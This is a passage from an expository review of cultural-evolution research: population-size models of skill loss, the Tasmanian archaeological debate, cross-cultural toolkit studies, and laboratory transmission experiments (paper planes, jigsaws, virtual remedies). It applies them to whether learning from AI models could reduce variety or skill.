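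Premo (2016), in *Effective Population Size and the Effects of Demography on Cultural Diversity*, separated the two quantities in a simulation. Groups of 5 to 105 learners passed on a skill for 1,000 generations, with Henrich's copying loss and spread. Premo varied the share of learners who copied the most skilled adult instead of a parent, and counted each adult's pupils. Under Henrich's rules, N_e fell as a larger share of learners copied the most skilled adult. The rate at which skill changed depended instead on the absolute number of learners who tried to copy that adult, according to Premo's notes to the simulation, *Effective population size and cultural evolution* (2016).

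The simulation also included an older model by the archaeologist Stephen Shennan, in which skilled people have more children and each learner looks for the best of five random adults. In that model, N_e rose when learners copied skilled adults more often. A few skilled families already had most of the children, so learning outside the family probably spread influence more widely. Premo concludes that the two models show different effects of population size, and that archaeologists shouldn't expect a head count to predict variety or skill in every case.

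A low N_e can still hurt skill if people don't choose their teacher for being good. Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, studied a group of 25 in which every newcomer copies one designated teacher. A new variant that is no better or worse than the existing one eventually takes over the whole group with probability 0.52 if the teacher invented it and 0.02 if anyone else did. When newcomers copy people at random, the probability is 0.04 whoever invented it.

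The other 24 people's small chances add up to 0.48, which brings the total to 1, the same as under random copying. Having a single teacher therefore doesn't change how often new variants replace old ones, unless the teacher is unusually inventive. But half of the successful variants come from the teacher, a successful variant spreads in about a fifth of the time, and the group has fewer distinct traits.

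*The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission* (Seki and Ihara, 2012) extended this to variants that people were more or less likely to keep, either because the variants helped them survive or were easier to stick with. When the teacher died, a randomly chosen person became the new teacher. If new variants were better than the old ones on average, a new variant took over with a probability of 0.225 when people learned from each other, but only 0.057 when they all learned from the teacher. If new variants were worse on average, the group with one teacher adopted slightly more of them. With one teacher, whether a variant spreads depends heavily on whether the next teacher happens to have it, so how good it is matters less.

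The contrast with Henrich's village depends on how the next teacher is chosen. If the best pupil always becomes the next teacher, a single source can improve without limit, but if a random pupil does, most good ideas never reach anyone else. An AI model falls somewhere between these cases. Users can switch to a better model, and developers try to improve their models, but a weaver who invents a stronger border has no sure way of getting it into the next version.

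### Claims about variety and claims about skill

Some fears are about variety, such as the fear that everyone will write in the same style, that regional methods will vanish, or that one mistaken belief will spread everywhere. The number of effective sources bears directly on these fears, as do K and the share of people who learn from AI. The fears could come true even if people wrote and wove better than ever.

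Fears that people will forget how to write or weave well are about skill, which depends on the number of learners, the copying loss and the spread of outcomes. The argument by Zhong and colleagues is also about skill, because a smaller spread would slow improvement even if N_e stayed the same. The number of effective sources doesn't determine the spread, because one teacher's pupils can vary widely in skill, while a hundred teachers who all drill the same exercises can produce nearly identical pupils.

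A loss of variety could still turn into a loss of skill. Pupils who all start from the same border may try the same changes and make the same mistakes, so fewer of them would stumble on something better than their teacher's work. In Henrich's terms, having fewer sources would then reduce the spread. His model doesn't include this link because it treats the spread as a fixed property of the skill. Evidence that AI users' essays resemble each other doesn't establish the link. To do that, researchers would have to compare unaided writing by people who learned with AI and people who learned without it, and check whether the best AI-taught writers stand out less from the average.

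## Whether the archaeological record supports the models

Henrich built his model to explain what happened to the tools of Aboriginal Tasmanians, and researchers still disagree about that case. Researchers have also compared the models with the spread of art and complex tools in the Stone Age, and with the toolkits of societies that anthropologists have described.

### Tasmania after the sea rose

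People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when land still joined it to Australia. The sea flooded that land at the end of the last ice age, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago by Henrich's dating, and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. The islanders then had no contact with anyone else until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century.

About 4,000 Tasmanians lived at that time, and their whole toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. According to Henrich, the people across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

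Tasmania's bone tools are better evidence of loss than its small toolkit, since the Tasmanians might never have had a larger one. People on the island made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, excavators found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear about 500 years later. The ratio would also have changed if people had made more stone tools, but Henrich reports that the bone tools became cruder and less varied. Stone tools improved a little over the same period, and his equation predicts this combination of gains and losses.

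Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish probably supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, three times as much as wallabies did. By 3,800 years ago, fish bones had also disappeared from every site. European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians were amazed at the size of the visitors' catches and refused to eat the fish. Henrich thought it especially revealing that nobody took up fishing again in almost four thousand years.

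Other archaeologists had suggested that the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons, for example because greased skin kept them warmer than clothing in their climate. Henrich replied that people in similar places should have made similar choices, and compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego lies ten degrees further south, is just as windy, and offered much the same food. Its Ona and Yahgan peoples fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, made awls and arrowheads from bone, and sewed skins into capes and leggings. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

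This comparison makes it hard to blame the climate. Its support for the equation is less clear, because contact with the north both added learners and gave the Fuegians access to other people's inventions. Mainland Australians never had the bow and arrow, so the Tasmanians would probably have lacked it even if the land bridge had survived.

### Were the lost skills difficult ones?

The same four researchers wrote two critiques of this case in 2016. One, by Vaesen and colleagues, attacked the models' assumptions. The other, *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology* by Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, argues that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that these were easy to make. A toolmaker broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on something rough.

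The Tasmanians kept making things much more difficult to make than bone points, including woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and necklaces of pierced shells. They also mined and traded ochre, and passed on many songs, dances and stories. If there were enough learners to keep up canoe building, there must have been enough for bone points, so a shortage of learners can't explain why the points disappeared.

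The logic is sound, but it depends on how difficult each craft was to copy, which both sides judged without measuring. They disagree even about the canoes, which Henrich described as crude rafts that women towed by swimming alongside, and Vaesen and colleagues describe as seaworthy boats. Henrich hoped archaeologists would run experiments to estimate the copying loss and the spread for different tools. Such estimates for bone points and baskets would do a lot to settle the argument.

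Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, but they said that bone tools should be considered as part of a larger package of skills. Some of the bone points were probably used to make warm clothes. If the islanders forgot how to make fitted clothing, which is difficult, they would have had no more use for those points, however easy the points were to make. Collard and colleagues also mention clothing, but suggest that conditions changed and people no longer needed the points. The finds fit both accounts, and because hide clothing seldom survives in the ground, excavators would have trouble telling whether people had forgotten how to make it or had stopped wanting it.

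The comparison with the mainland has a more basic problem. Henrich took his figures from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who proposed the idea of a Tasmanian decline in the 1970s. According to Collard and colleagues, Jones had set the Tasmanian total against a rough guess at the combined total for several mainland peoples. Counting only tools for getting food, and counting them the same way for each people, gives much smaller differences:

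| People | Tools for getting food | Parts in those tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the normal range. That is fair for the number of tools, and the counts contradict the claim of "hundreds" of extra ones. It is less convincing for the number of parts, since the Pitapita had four times as many as the Tasmanians. The three island peoples also had the three smallest toolkits. Isolation would predict this, but five cases are too few to show that it was the cause, and islands differ from the Australian interior in many other ways.

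### Fish and dates

The end of fishing is even less certain than the end of bone tools. Collard and colleagues cite the historian Rebe Taylor, who found records suggesting that some Tasmanians ate fish when Europeans arrived. They also cite Bassett's argument that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich had already replied to Bassett that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones don't. He added that it would be just as puzzling if the islanders had never learned to fish. Collard and colleagues accept that both challenges have problems.

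They also doubt that giving up fish was a mistake. Claes Andersson and Dwight Read had pointed out that seals and shellfish already gave the Tasmanians plenty of protein, and that fish wouldn't have supplied the carbohydrates they lacked, so fishing may not have been worth the effort. Britain's first farmers ate no seafood even when they lived beside the sea, and their numbers were growing fast. Since people can do well without fish, the end of fishing isn't proof of a lost skill, though the British example doesn't show why the Tasmanians stopped eating fish.

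The dates are also hard to reconcile with Henrich's model. In the simple form of his equation, skill starts to fall as soon as the number of learners does. The worked example with 1,000 learners loses 0.52 in skill per generation, which adds up to the whole copying loss of 8 in about fifteen generations, or roughly 400 years. Bone tools lasted at least 6,500 years after the island was cut off. Decline could be that slow if the skill was only just below its threshold, or if the number of learners shrank over a long period, but no independent evidence supports either explanation.

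*The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues, 2024) makes the gap longer by dating the island's isolation to about 14,000 years ago. Cosgrove was one of the four critics, and the paper reanalyses material that Jones dug up at Oatlands in 1964. It also notes that nobody has found an undisputed site in eastern Tasmania from before the end of the ice age, although there are many in the southwest. Comparing toolkits from before and after the flooding is therefore partly a comparison of two regions where people lived differently.

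Tasmania is a good place to test the theory because the sea gave its population clearer boundaries than most prehistoric groups had. But the evidence that a difficult skill disappeared there is weak, and nobody has measured the fall in the number of learners, which Henrich inferred from geography.

### Art, ornaments and the size of Stone Age populations

Powell, Shennan and Thomas also applied their model to the appearance of art, ornaments and more complex tools. These became common in Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, about 45,000 years ago. Similar objects appeared earlier in parts of Africa, and in some places they vanished again. The researchers used genetic data from living people to estimate how densely Europe was populated when the Upper Palaeolithic began. They then estimated when other regions reached the same density, and checked whether such objects appeared there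 at about that time.

The dates matched in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. The new behaviour also disappeared from sub-Saharan Africa between about 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, even though the estimated density didn't fall below the threshold. Collard and colleagues therefore call the results mixed.

Later genetic estimates, based on whole genomes, conflicted with the models in other ways. They put Europe's population at a historic low when the Upper Palaeolithic began, and Africa's in decline when the new behaviour first appeared there, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago. Other evidence also failed to show population growth when the models predict it. When more people gather shellfish, fewer shellfish live long enough to grow large. Richard Klein and Teresa Steele used this to track population in South Africa and found that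 shellfish stayed the same size until the Later Stone Age, long after the first bursts of complex behaviour. The Upper Palaeolithic began in Upper Egypt when very few people lived there.

Vaesen and colleagues argued that complexity should rise whenever a population grows, not only when it reaches a certain density. That seems too strict, since a population can grow a lot without crossing the threshold for any skill.

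The reply from Henrich and colleagues is mostly about the genetics. Researchers estimate past population size from how far back people's DNA lineages meet in a common ancestor. If a population consists of groups that rarely mix, the lineages meet further back, and the population looks larger than it was. Mazet and others showed in 2016 that this problem affects every method of this kind, including the whole-genome method the critics relied on. Powell and colleagues had allowed for it by trusting only estimates for regions with good evidence of mixing, which excluded the parts of Asia where their dates didn't match.

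This weakens both the critics' new mismatches and the original matches. More movement between groups sustains more difficult skills in the model by Powell and colleagues, but it makes the population look smaller in genetic data. Henrich and colleagues accept that this limits the use of genetic estimates for studying culture unless researchers can correct for how divided the population was. For now, the spread of modern behaviour is weak evidence either for or against the models.

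### Counting tools across societies

Researchers can avoid the problem of prehistoric population sizes by comparing societies that outsiders have described in writing. Vaesen and colleagues accept a test only if it sets population size against at least one other explanation, and they found eight that did. Two supported an effect of population and six did not:

| Who or what researchers compared | What they measured | Did population size matter? |
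|---|---|---|
| 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania | Tools for marine hunting, and parts per tool | Yes |
| 40 farming and herding groups | Tools and their parts | Yes |
| 20 hunter-gatherer groups worldwide (two studies) | Toolkit complexity | No; the risk of food shortage did, and in one study so did mobility |
| 49 hunter-gatherer groups from several continents | Toolkit complexity | No; the risk of food shortage did |
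| 85 hunter-gatherer groups in western North America | All items and techniques | No; environmental risk did |
| Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Types of stone point | No; global temperature did |
| Central Californian coast, 950 to 700 years ago | A switch from nets to hooks | An economic explanation fitted better |

In the Oceanic study, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that population still predicted the number and complexity of tools after they allowed for the risk of food shortage and for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each group. Collard and his co-workers found the same among the farmers and herders.

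Both positive results come from people who produced their own food, and all the negative ones come from hunter-gatherers. Collard and colleagues consider this decisive for the Stone Age, when everyone was a hunter-gatherer. It is less decisive for the general theory, which doesn't depend on how people get their food.

The score of two against six also overstates the number of independent tests. Dwight Read reused the data on 20 groups from an earlier study by Collard and others, and the sample of 49 expands the same collection. Henrich and colleagues count these three studies as one. They also reject the Californian study because, they say, it contains no empirical test. That is a little unfair, because the study did compare two explanations with dated finds. Without the Californian study, three separate sets of evidence count against an effect of population and two count for it.

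Henrich and colleagues also list research that the critics left out, including studies of language. In Polynesia, larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. Languages with more speakers also tend to have a slightly larger number of distinct sounds. Since most people learn a language from its speakers, the number of speakers is probably a better estimate of how many people share information than a village census is. But words are usually easy to copy, so their loss in small populations looks more like drift than like the decline of a difficult skill.

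The same doubt applies to toolkits. Most of these studies count the kinds of tool a society has or the parts in each tool, but a society could keep all its tools and make them badly. A link between population and the number of tools could therefore also come from drift, even if no one copied the best toolmaker.

### Risk, movement and specialists

The main rival explanation to population size is environmental risk. The archaeologist Robin Torrence argued in 1989 that people make more specialised tools when failing to find food would be disastrous, and that specialised tools tend to have more parts. The Inuit, for example, hunted seals in open water with harpoons that had floats attached, so that a wounded seal couldn't easily dive. Someone who can eat plants or shellfish all year has less reason to make such tools.

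Risk, the strongest competitor to population size as an explanation, predicted toolkit complexity in most of the hunter-gatherer studies but not in the study of farmers and herders. Vaesen and colleagues object that population size also predicts complexity in only some samples, and they conclude that risk is probably not a universal explanation either.

Mobility favours a small toolkit because people who often move camp have to carry what they own. Read found signs of this effect alongside that of risk. But mobility doesn't explain every small toolkit. Henrich points out that the Yahgan travelled by canoe and still had no pottery, fishhooks or fish traps.

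Specialisation is the most serious problem for the two positive studies, because neither accounted for it. Larger societies tend to have more full-time specialists. The sample of farmers and herders included peoples as large as those of Korea and Vietnam, who could have many crafts because they divide labour rather than because more people learn each craft. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that specialisation may also make a society more likely to lose knowledge, as happened with the potter's wheel in the Levant.

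A complex toolkit might also produce a large population instead of depending on one, because better nets and boats feed more people. Powell and colleagues thought that accumulated skills might increase population density, but they left this out of their model. Comparing societies at a single moment can't tell us which caused the other, so evidence that follows one place over time is more useful.

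Around 950 years ago, people on California's central coast began to replace fishing nets with hooks and lines, which brought in less food for the time spent. The population was falling, so the switch could have been a loss of skill of the kind Henrich described. Brian Codding and Terry Jones reasoned that people losing a skill would slide slowly back to a method they already knew, but the switch was fast and the hooks were of a new kind. Net fishing needs a team, and it had probably become less worthwhile than fishing alone.

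Henrich and colleagues object to treating these explanations as mutually exclusive. Climate may affect how many people a region can feed and how often they meet, and a change in climate cut Tasmania off. They are right that several causes can operate together, but the studies in the table analyzed population alongside risk, and population added no explanatory power among hunter-gatherers.

### What a census misses

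They mainly object that the hunter-gatherer studies counted the people who lived in one place, or the people an anthropologist happened to describe, instead of the people who shared information.

The western North American data show that a group's population can differ from the number of people its members learn from. The sample treats nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. Several Californian peoples used the same shell money, which came from as far away as British Columbia. Treating each of these groups as an isolated pool of learners is like expecting larger American cities to have more kinds of tools than smaller ones.

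The population counts are also doubtful. Almost all the hunter-gatherer studies used figures collected by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared them with another survey for fifteen Californian groups, and only one figure matched. Binford gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, and the other survey gives 3,900. Errors of this size tend to hide a real relationship, so a negative result is weak evidence that there is none.

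Collard and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this objection. They said that most of the figures for hunter-gatherers came from the same kind of source as the figures for food producers, and that the food-producer figures had given the positive result. Henrich and colleagues disagree, saying that the farming sample used other sources and consisted largely of distinct peoples who married among themselves, many of them on islands or behind mountains.

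The critics' other answer is stronger. Hunter-gatherers have more complex tools where the land is less productive. If true population size explained this, the largest populations would have to live in the poorest environments, and the evidence suggests the opposite. This answers the objection that the head counts contain errors, but not the objection that a head count can differ from the number of people who learn from one another. People spread thinly over poor land may travel further and know more distant groups than people on rich land do.

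Simulations since then have shown that this is at least possible. In *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, which covers the past 120,000 years, simulated camps with more people developed more complex traits. The correlation was stronger when camps adopted more traits from distant camps (0.47 at the highest rate of adoption and 0.27 at the lowest). Even when a worsening climate reduced the population, camps could keep useful traits if they adopted them from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them. But these results follow from the simulation's rules and don't show how often real camps learned from one another.

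If researchers can explain every negative result by contact that nobody measured, no comparison of toolkits could count against the theory. Henrich and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying that a fair test would use peoples who share a language, marry among themselves and control a territory. They also suggest measuring contact by the share of tools that two groups have in common. That could become circular, since the tools would then help define the population that is supposed to explain them. Marriage records or the movement of shells and stone would be safer evidence, because researchers can collect them without counting tools.

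A fair test would fix the boundaries of each pool of learners in advance and then check whether larger pools had more difficult skills, controlling for risk and specialisation. The Oceanic study came closest, because the sea limits contact there, but it compared only ten groups. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, a later simulation paper, still calls the link between population and toolkit size highly debated. The tests so far have been too weak to confirm the theory or rule it out.

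### From stone tools to AI

Numbers from this evidence can't be used in an argument about AI. Nobody has measured the number of learners, the number of effective sources or the spread of outcomes for any prehistoric craft. Even the figure of 800 to 1,000 Tasmanian learners was reached by subtracting some people from a head count. Most of these studies cover societies of between a few hundred and a few thousand people, so extending their results to a billion AI users relies on the equation far outside the range where anyone has tested it.

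The Tasmanian case is also different in that the islanders lost contact with people elsewhere, while a person who starts using a chatbot gains access to more information. The closer parallel is a group that abandons a craft after meeting outsiders. The weaving technique that Adrian Bell studied in Tonga was new to his learners because earlier weavers had lost it. According to Henrich and colleagues, it had impressed Captain Cook's expedition but disappeared after Europeans arrived, and weavers began to reconstruct it only when someone found a tattered piece in a museum. Whether Tongans still wanted to make good weaving may have mattered more than how many of them could see it.

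The rival explanations therefore matter as much for AI as the population models do. People who stop writing their own reports or doing their own translations may, like the Californian fishers, be switching to a method that suits them better. By Codding and Jones's reasoning, a rapid switch to a new tool suggests changed incentives, whereas a slow return to simpler methods suggests failing skill. The spread of AI looks much more like a change in incentives.

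Abandoning a skill for good reasons can still do harm, because people stop passing it on and the reasons may change after the last experts have died. But the concern about AI then depends on how many people keep practising once it can do the work. Researchers can observe that directly, and the Tasmanian evidence adds very little.

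## What laboratory experiments show about group size and contact

In a laboratory, researchers can set the number of learners and decide who sees whose work, which they can't do for prehistoric Tasmania. Derex and Brand, in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, describe two common designs. In a transmission chain, each person or small group learns from what the previous one made and then leaves. In a closed group, the same people keep working on a task and can see each other's results.

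Most researchers who have used these designs to study group size found that larger groups did better. In 2020 Derex and Mesoudi counted five such experiments and two that showed no benefit. The results differ largely because some experiments let participants choose whose work to look at and others did not.

### Arrowheads and fishing nets

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in France into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each man watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then played 15 rounds of a computer game, drawing one or the other. The game scored each drawing by how much food the tool would catch. Between rounds, players saw their teammates' scores, and each could copy one teammate's design.

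Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) report in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* that most players' first tools were worse than the ones they had seen in a video. Only groups of 8 and 16 ended with a better arrowhead, the simpler tool, and only they ended with a net at least as good as the video's. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8.

In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Their argument concerned groups in which nobody was still making nets by the last round. From the figures in *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014), the number of such groups works out at 8 of 15 pairs, 5 of 12 groups of four, 2 of 12 groups of eight and 1 of 12 groups of sixteen.

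A group gives up nets only if every member does, so larger groups are more likely to keep them through numbers alone. If 8 of 15 pairs gave up nets, and each man decided independently, each had about a 73 percent chance of ending up with arrowheads. At that rate, we would expect about one group of eight and no group of sixteen to give up nets, slightly fewer than actually did. By this reasoning, men in the larger groups were individually more likely to abandon nets, the harder tool.

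Derex replied that the calculation works only if group members act independently, and that these players were copying each other. A statistical analysis of individual players estimated an 80 percent chance that a man playing alone would end on arrowheads. Given that estimate, the number of groups that gave up was about what chance would produce at every group size. The share of players making nets rose a little with group size, but a trend that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine.

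So there is no good evidence that individual men in larger groups were better or worse at keeping up the net. Larger groups kept it because they were more likely to include someone still making it. Derex points out that this is the main way population size works in the theory, which seems a fair answer. Andersson and Read also didn't dispute the improvement in arrowheads.

### More people to learn from

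In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman, Henrich and colleagues compared chains of learners with one person per generation and chains with five. Participants drew a symbol with complicated graphics software or tied a difficult knot, and the next generation learned from their written instructions, finished work or videos. With five people per generation, the symbols became more complex as the instructions improved, and the knot was more likely to survive.

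Participants in the larger chains could study all five of their predecessors, but Kempe and Mesoudi note that most copied the most successful one. The larger chains therefore had five times as many learners, but most learners still relied on roughly one source.

Kempe and Mesoudi tested whether people also gain from combining several sources. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each to complete as much as they could of a 100-piece jigsaw without seeing a picture of the finished puzzle. The students were divided into ten chains of four generations, five with one person per generation and five with three. Everyone started from scratch but could see the previous generation's unfinished puzzles. The number of pieces people connected rose over the generations in the chains with three people per generation, but not in the chains with one. Together, the three puzzles in each generation also covered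 more of the picture than those of the generation before, which suggests that participants were combining parts that different people had solved.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Kempe and Mesoudi tested each kind of chain separately for a trend but didn't test the difference between them, and they had only five chains of each kind. The numbers of learners and sources tripled together, so the result can't show which mattered.

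*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. Participants learned either twice from the same person or once each from two people, and they passed on more when they learned from two people. Different people presumably forget different things, so one person's account can fill the gaps in another's.

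### Paper planes

Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, asked 300 people in chains of ten to fold paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Before folding their own, participants watched one, two or three other people at work and saw finished planes with their distances. In chains where participants watched one or two people, planes flew further as the chain went on. In chains where they watched three, distances did not clearly improve, though the differences between the three kinds of chain were small enough to be due to chance.

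The researchers suspected that time pressure was the cause. Everyone had five minutes to watch, no matter how many people they were watching. In the chains where they watched three people, someone new arrived every 100 seconds, and finished planes came off display just as fast.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed this problem by giving participants 90 seconds to study each plane. They tested 543 students, 31 of whom worked alone. The others formed chains of eight generations, with one, two or four people in each generation. Each person in a chain studied all the planes from the previous generation, folded one in five minutes and threw it three times, and the longest flight counted. The students working alone folded eight planes each, studying their own last plane before each new one.

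Between the first generation and the eighth, flight distance changed by:

| Planes each participant studied | Change in flight distance |
|---|---|
| Their own previous plane | +1.38 m |
| One person's plane | +1.21 m |
| Two people's planes | +0.22 m |
| Four people's planes | −0.23 m |

The larger groups started with an advantage, since the best of four first-generation planes usually flew further than a single one. Their planes also varied more. These groups met the conditions for improvement in Henrich's model but still didn't improve.

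Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes were too much to remember. People can hold about four items in mind, and each plane involves at least three: its shape, how far it flew and how to fold it. To test this, they had raters judge how closely each new plane resembled the earlier ones. Participants made closer copies of planes that had flown further, but the average resemblance was lower when they had seen more planes.

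This doesn't show that they copied less accurately. The raters compared 1,449 pairs of photographs, exactly enough to pair each plane with every plane its maker had studied. A participant who copied one of four planes perfectly and ignored the other three would therefore get a low average. Participants also favoured better planes about as strongly with four planes as with one, which doesn't fit the idea that they had lost track of which was best.

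Kempe and Mesoudi had already offered another explanation for Caldwell and Millen's result. They picture a task as a landscape in which height stands for performance. A jigsaw has a single hill, because every correct piece improves performance. Paper planes have several hills with valleys between them, so a plane that mixes two good designs may fly worse than either. Fay and colleagues found that participants who had studied more planes made planes with more folds, so some may well have been mixing designs. They acknowledge that their data can't separate this explanation from the one about memory.

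J. P. Martens objected in a letter that participants couldn't choose whom to learn from. People normally pay more attention to some teachers than others, for example because of prestige, and Martens suggested that larger groups would have improved if the students could have done this. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, in *Reply to Martens*, called this plausible but said they had deliberately excluded such choices to measure the effect of size alone. They added that larger groups also produce more bad planes. People might avoid these by other means, such as talking in pairs or writing things down. Derex and Mesoudi raised much the same objection, since Henrich's model assumes that learners pick the best source and ignore the others.

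The objection is strong, but the students could still choose which plane to copy, because each plane lay beside a note of its distance. The only restriction was that they had to spend 90 seconds on each one. If Fay and colleagues are right about memory, having to look at a few poor examples is enough to cancel the benefit of a larger group, an effect that Henrich's model leaves out.

Paper planes are also a poor test of whether small groups lose difficult skills. In Henrich's equation, a chain of single learners improves only if the average learner does better than the person they copied. The students in these chains did better on average, so folding a plane involves almost no copying loss that a larger group could make up for. The result counts against the claim that larger groups improve faster, but we can learn little from it about skills that are hard to pass on.

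### Repeated work and practice

Derex and colleagues ran an experiment with 570 people in 2024. Participants combined simple materials into tools, and tools into better tools, until they could carve and decorate virtual totem poles. Some worked in groups of two or four for 25 minutes and could look up each other's discoveries at any time. Others worked one after another in chains of four, and each person had 25 minutes and a record of the previous person's discoveries.

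Groups of four scored higher than pairs, but they wasted more effort on combinations the group had already tried. The chance that a combination was new to the group was 0.45 in pairs and 0.34 in groups of four. At those rates, if everyone tried equally many combinations, doubling the group from two to four would produce only about 50 percent more new ones. Members of the larger groups also spent more time checking what the others had done.

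Participants who worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days beat both the groups and the chains. Recipes for earlier discoveries carried over between sessions, but players had to make the tools again each time. By the fourth session, people working alone needed about 3 minutes to remake them, while the fourth person in a chain needed almost 9, which left less time for new discoveries.

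This supports the argument by Vaesen and colleagues that a smaller population could make up for having fewer learners by practicing more. The support is limited, because a person's practice ends when they die, while a chain of learners can continue. Derex and colleagues also point out that the lone participants had four times as much experience as anyone in a chain, so the comparison doesn't show that culture adds nothing to what individuals can do.

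### Learners and sources

Researchers cite all of these experiments as tests of population size, but the designs changed different things:

| Experiment | Learners in each group or generation | Whose work each learner could use | Did larger groups do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads and nets (2013) | 2, 4, 8 or 16 | One teammate's, chosen by score | Yes, up to 8 |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues, symbols and knots | 1 or 5 | Everyone's, but most copied the best | Yes |
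| Kempe and Mesoudi, jigsaws | 1 or 3 | Everyone's, in combination | Yes |
| Caldwell and Millen, paper planes | 1, 2 or 3 | Everyone's, in a fixed total time | No |
| Fay and colleagues, paper planes | 1, 2 or 4 | Everyone's, for 90 seconds each | No, they did worse |
| Derex and colleagues, totem poles | 2 or 4 | Anyone's, at any time | Yes, with more repeated work |

Having more learners helped when each could go straight to the best work, and having more sources helped when their contributions could be added together, as in a jigsaw. Neither helped in the paper-plane experiments, where participants had to divide their attention among designs that don't combine well.

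### Why full contact can trap a group

Other experiments kept the number of people the same and changed how much contact they had. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) used an earlier version of the totem-pole game. In some groups of six, all players could see each other's discoveries. In others, each player could see the discoveries of only one other person at a time, and the pairs changed during the game. Derex and Brand report that groups of six did better than groups of three, and that the groups with changing pairs did best.

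In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students play a game in which each got 72 tries at mixing a remedy for a virtual virus. Players started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time. One of the 56 possible mixtures produced the first new ingredient on path A, and another produced the first on path B. Each path then had two more new ingredients to discover. To progress further, players had to mix the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

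Half of the 24 groups had full contact, so after every try all six members saw what the others had made and how well it worked. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 tries players saw only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three tries and then returned to their own.

| Groups that found the third ingredient | Full contact (12 groups) | Partial contact (12 groups) |
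|---|---|---|
| On path A | 6 | 11 |
| On path B | 4 | 8 |
| On both paths | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that completed both paths went on to combine them. No group with full contact ever got that far.

The scoring gave hardly anyone a reason to look for path B after finding the first new ingredient on path A. The best starting mixtures on the two paths were worth 48 points each, but every mixture that contained the new ingredient earned a bonus of 43 points on top of its own score. To look for path B, a player would have had to go back to mixtures worth 48 points at most, while teammates scored more.

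Players also copied quickly, adopting a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery in almost 70 percent of cases. The whole group therefore soon followed whichever path someone found first, even though the other was just as good and the group would eventually need both. On average, groups with full contact stopped improving their remedies by the 35th try.

People in the separate pairs copied success just as readily, but a discovery could reach only one other person during the first half of the game. Different pairs often took different paths, and the visits then let them share what they had found. Five of the groups with partial contact still failed to complete both paths. In three of these, all the pairs had ended up on the same path, and the other two ran out of time.

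Groups with full contact did better at first, and groups with partial contact overtook them only after the visits began. Someone who stopped the game halfway would have concluded that more contact is always better.

The experiment shows how a group can become trapped, but not how often this happens, because Derex and Boyd designed a game in which progress required both paths. They discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which better-connected groups did better. Participants in that experiment searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump to any point at any time, so a group that had settled on a mediocre spot could still find a better one. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like their own game, since most inventions depend on earlier ones. That seems right for many inventions, but people also solve plenty of problems where they can easily start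 over.

### An intermediate degree of separation

Players in the remedy game copied almost perfectly because they could look up exactly how a teammate had made an ingredient, so a pair could work alone without losing anything. Outside the laboratory, a small isolated group is more likely to lose skills, and Derex and Boyd expected the best level of contact to balance this risk against the benefit of variety.

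Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, used a computer simulation to vary how far a population of constant size was divided into separate groups. Undivided populations could maintain complex skills but had too little variety to produce the most complex ones. Highly divided populations had plenty of variety but couldn't maintain complex skills. Skills accumulated fastest at an intermediate degree of separation.

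Other simulations also found a trade-off. In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, people in more structured networks combined ideas into valuable products more easily, but the products spread more slowly and were more likely to die out. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations kept more skills, while better-connected groups became more proficient at fewer skills. Proficiency rose suddenly once people had about five contacts each.

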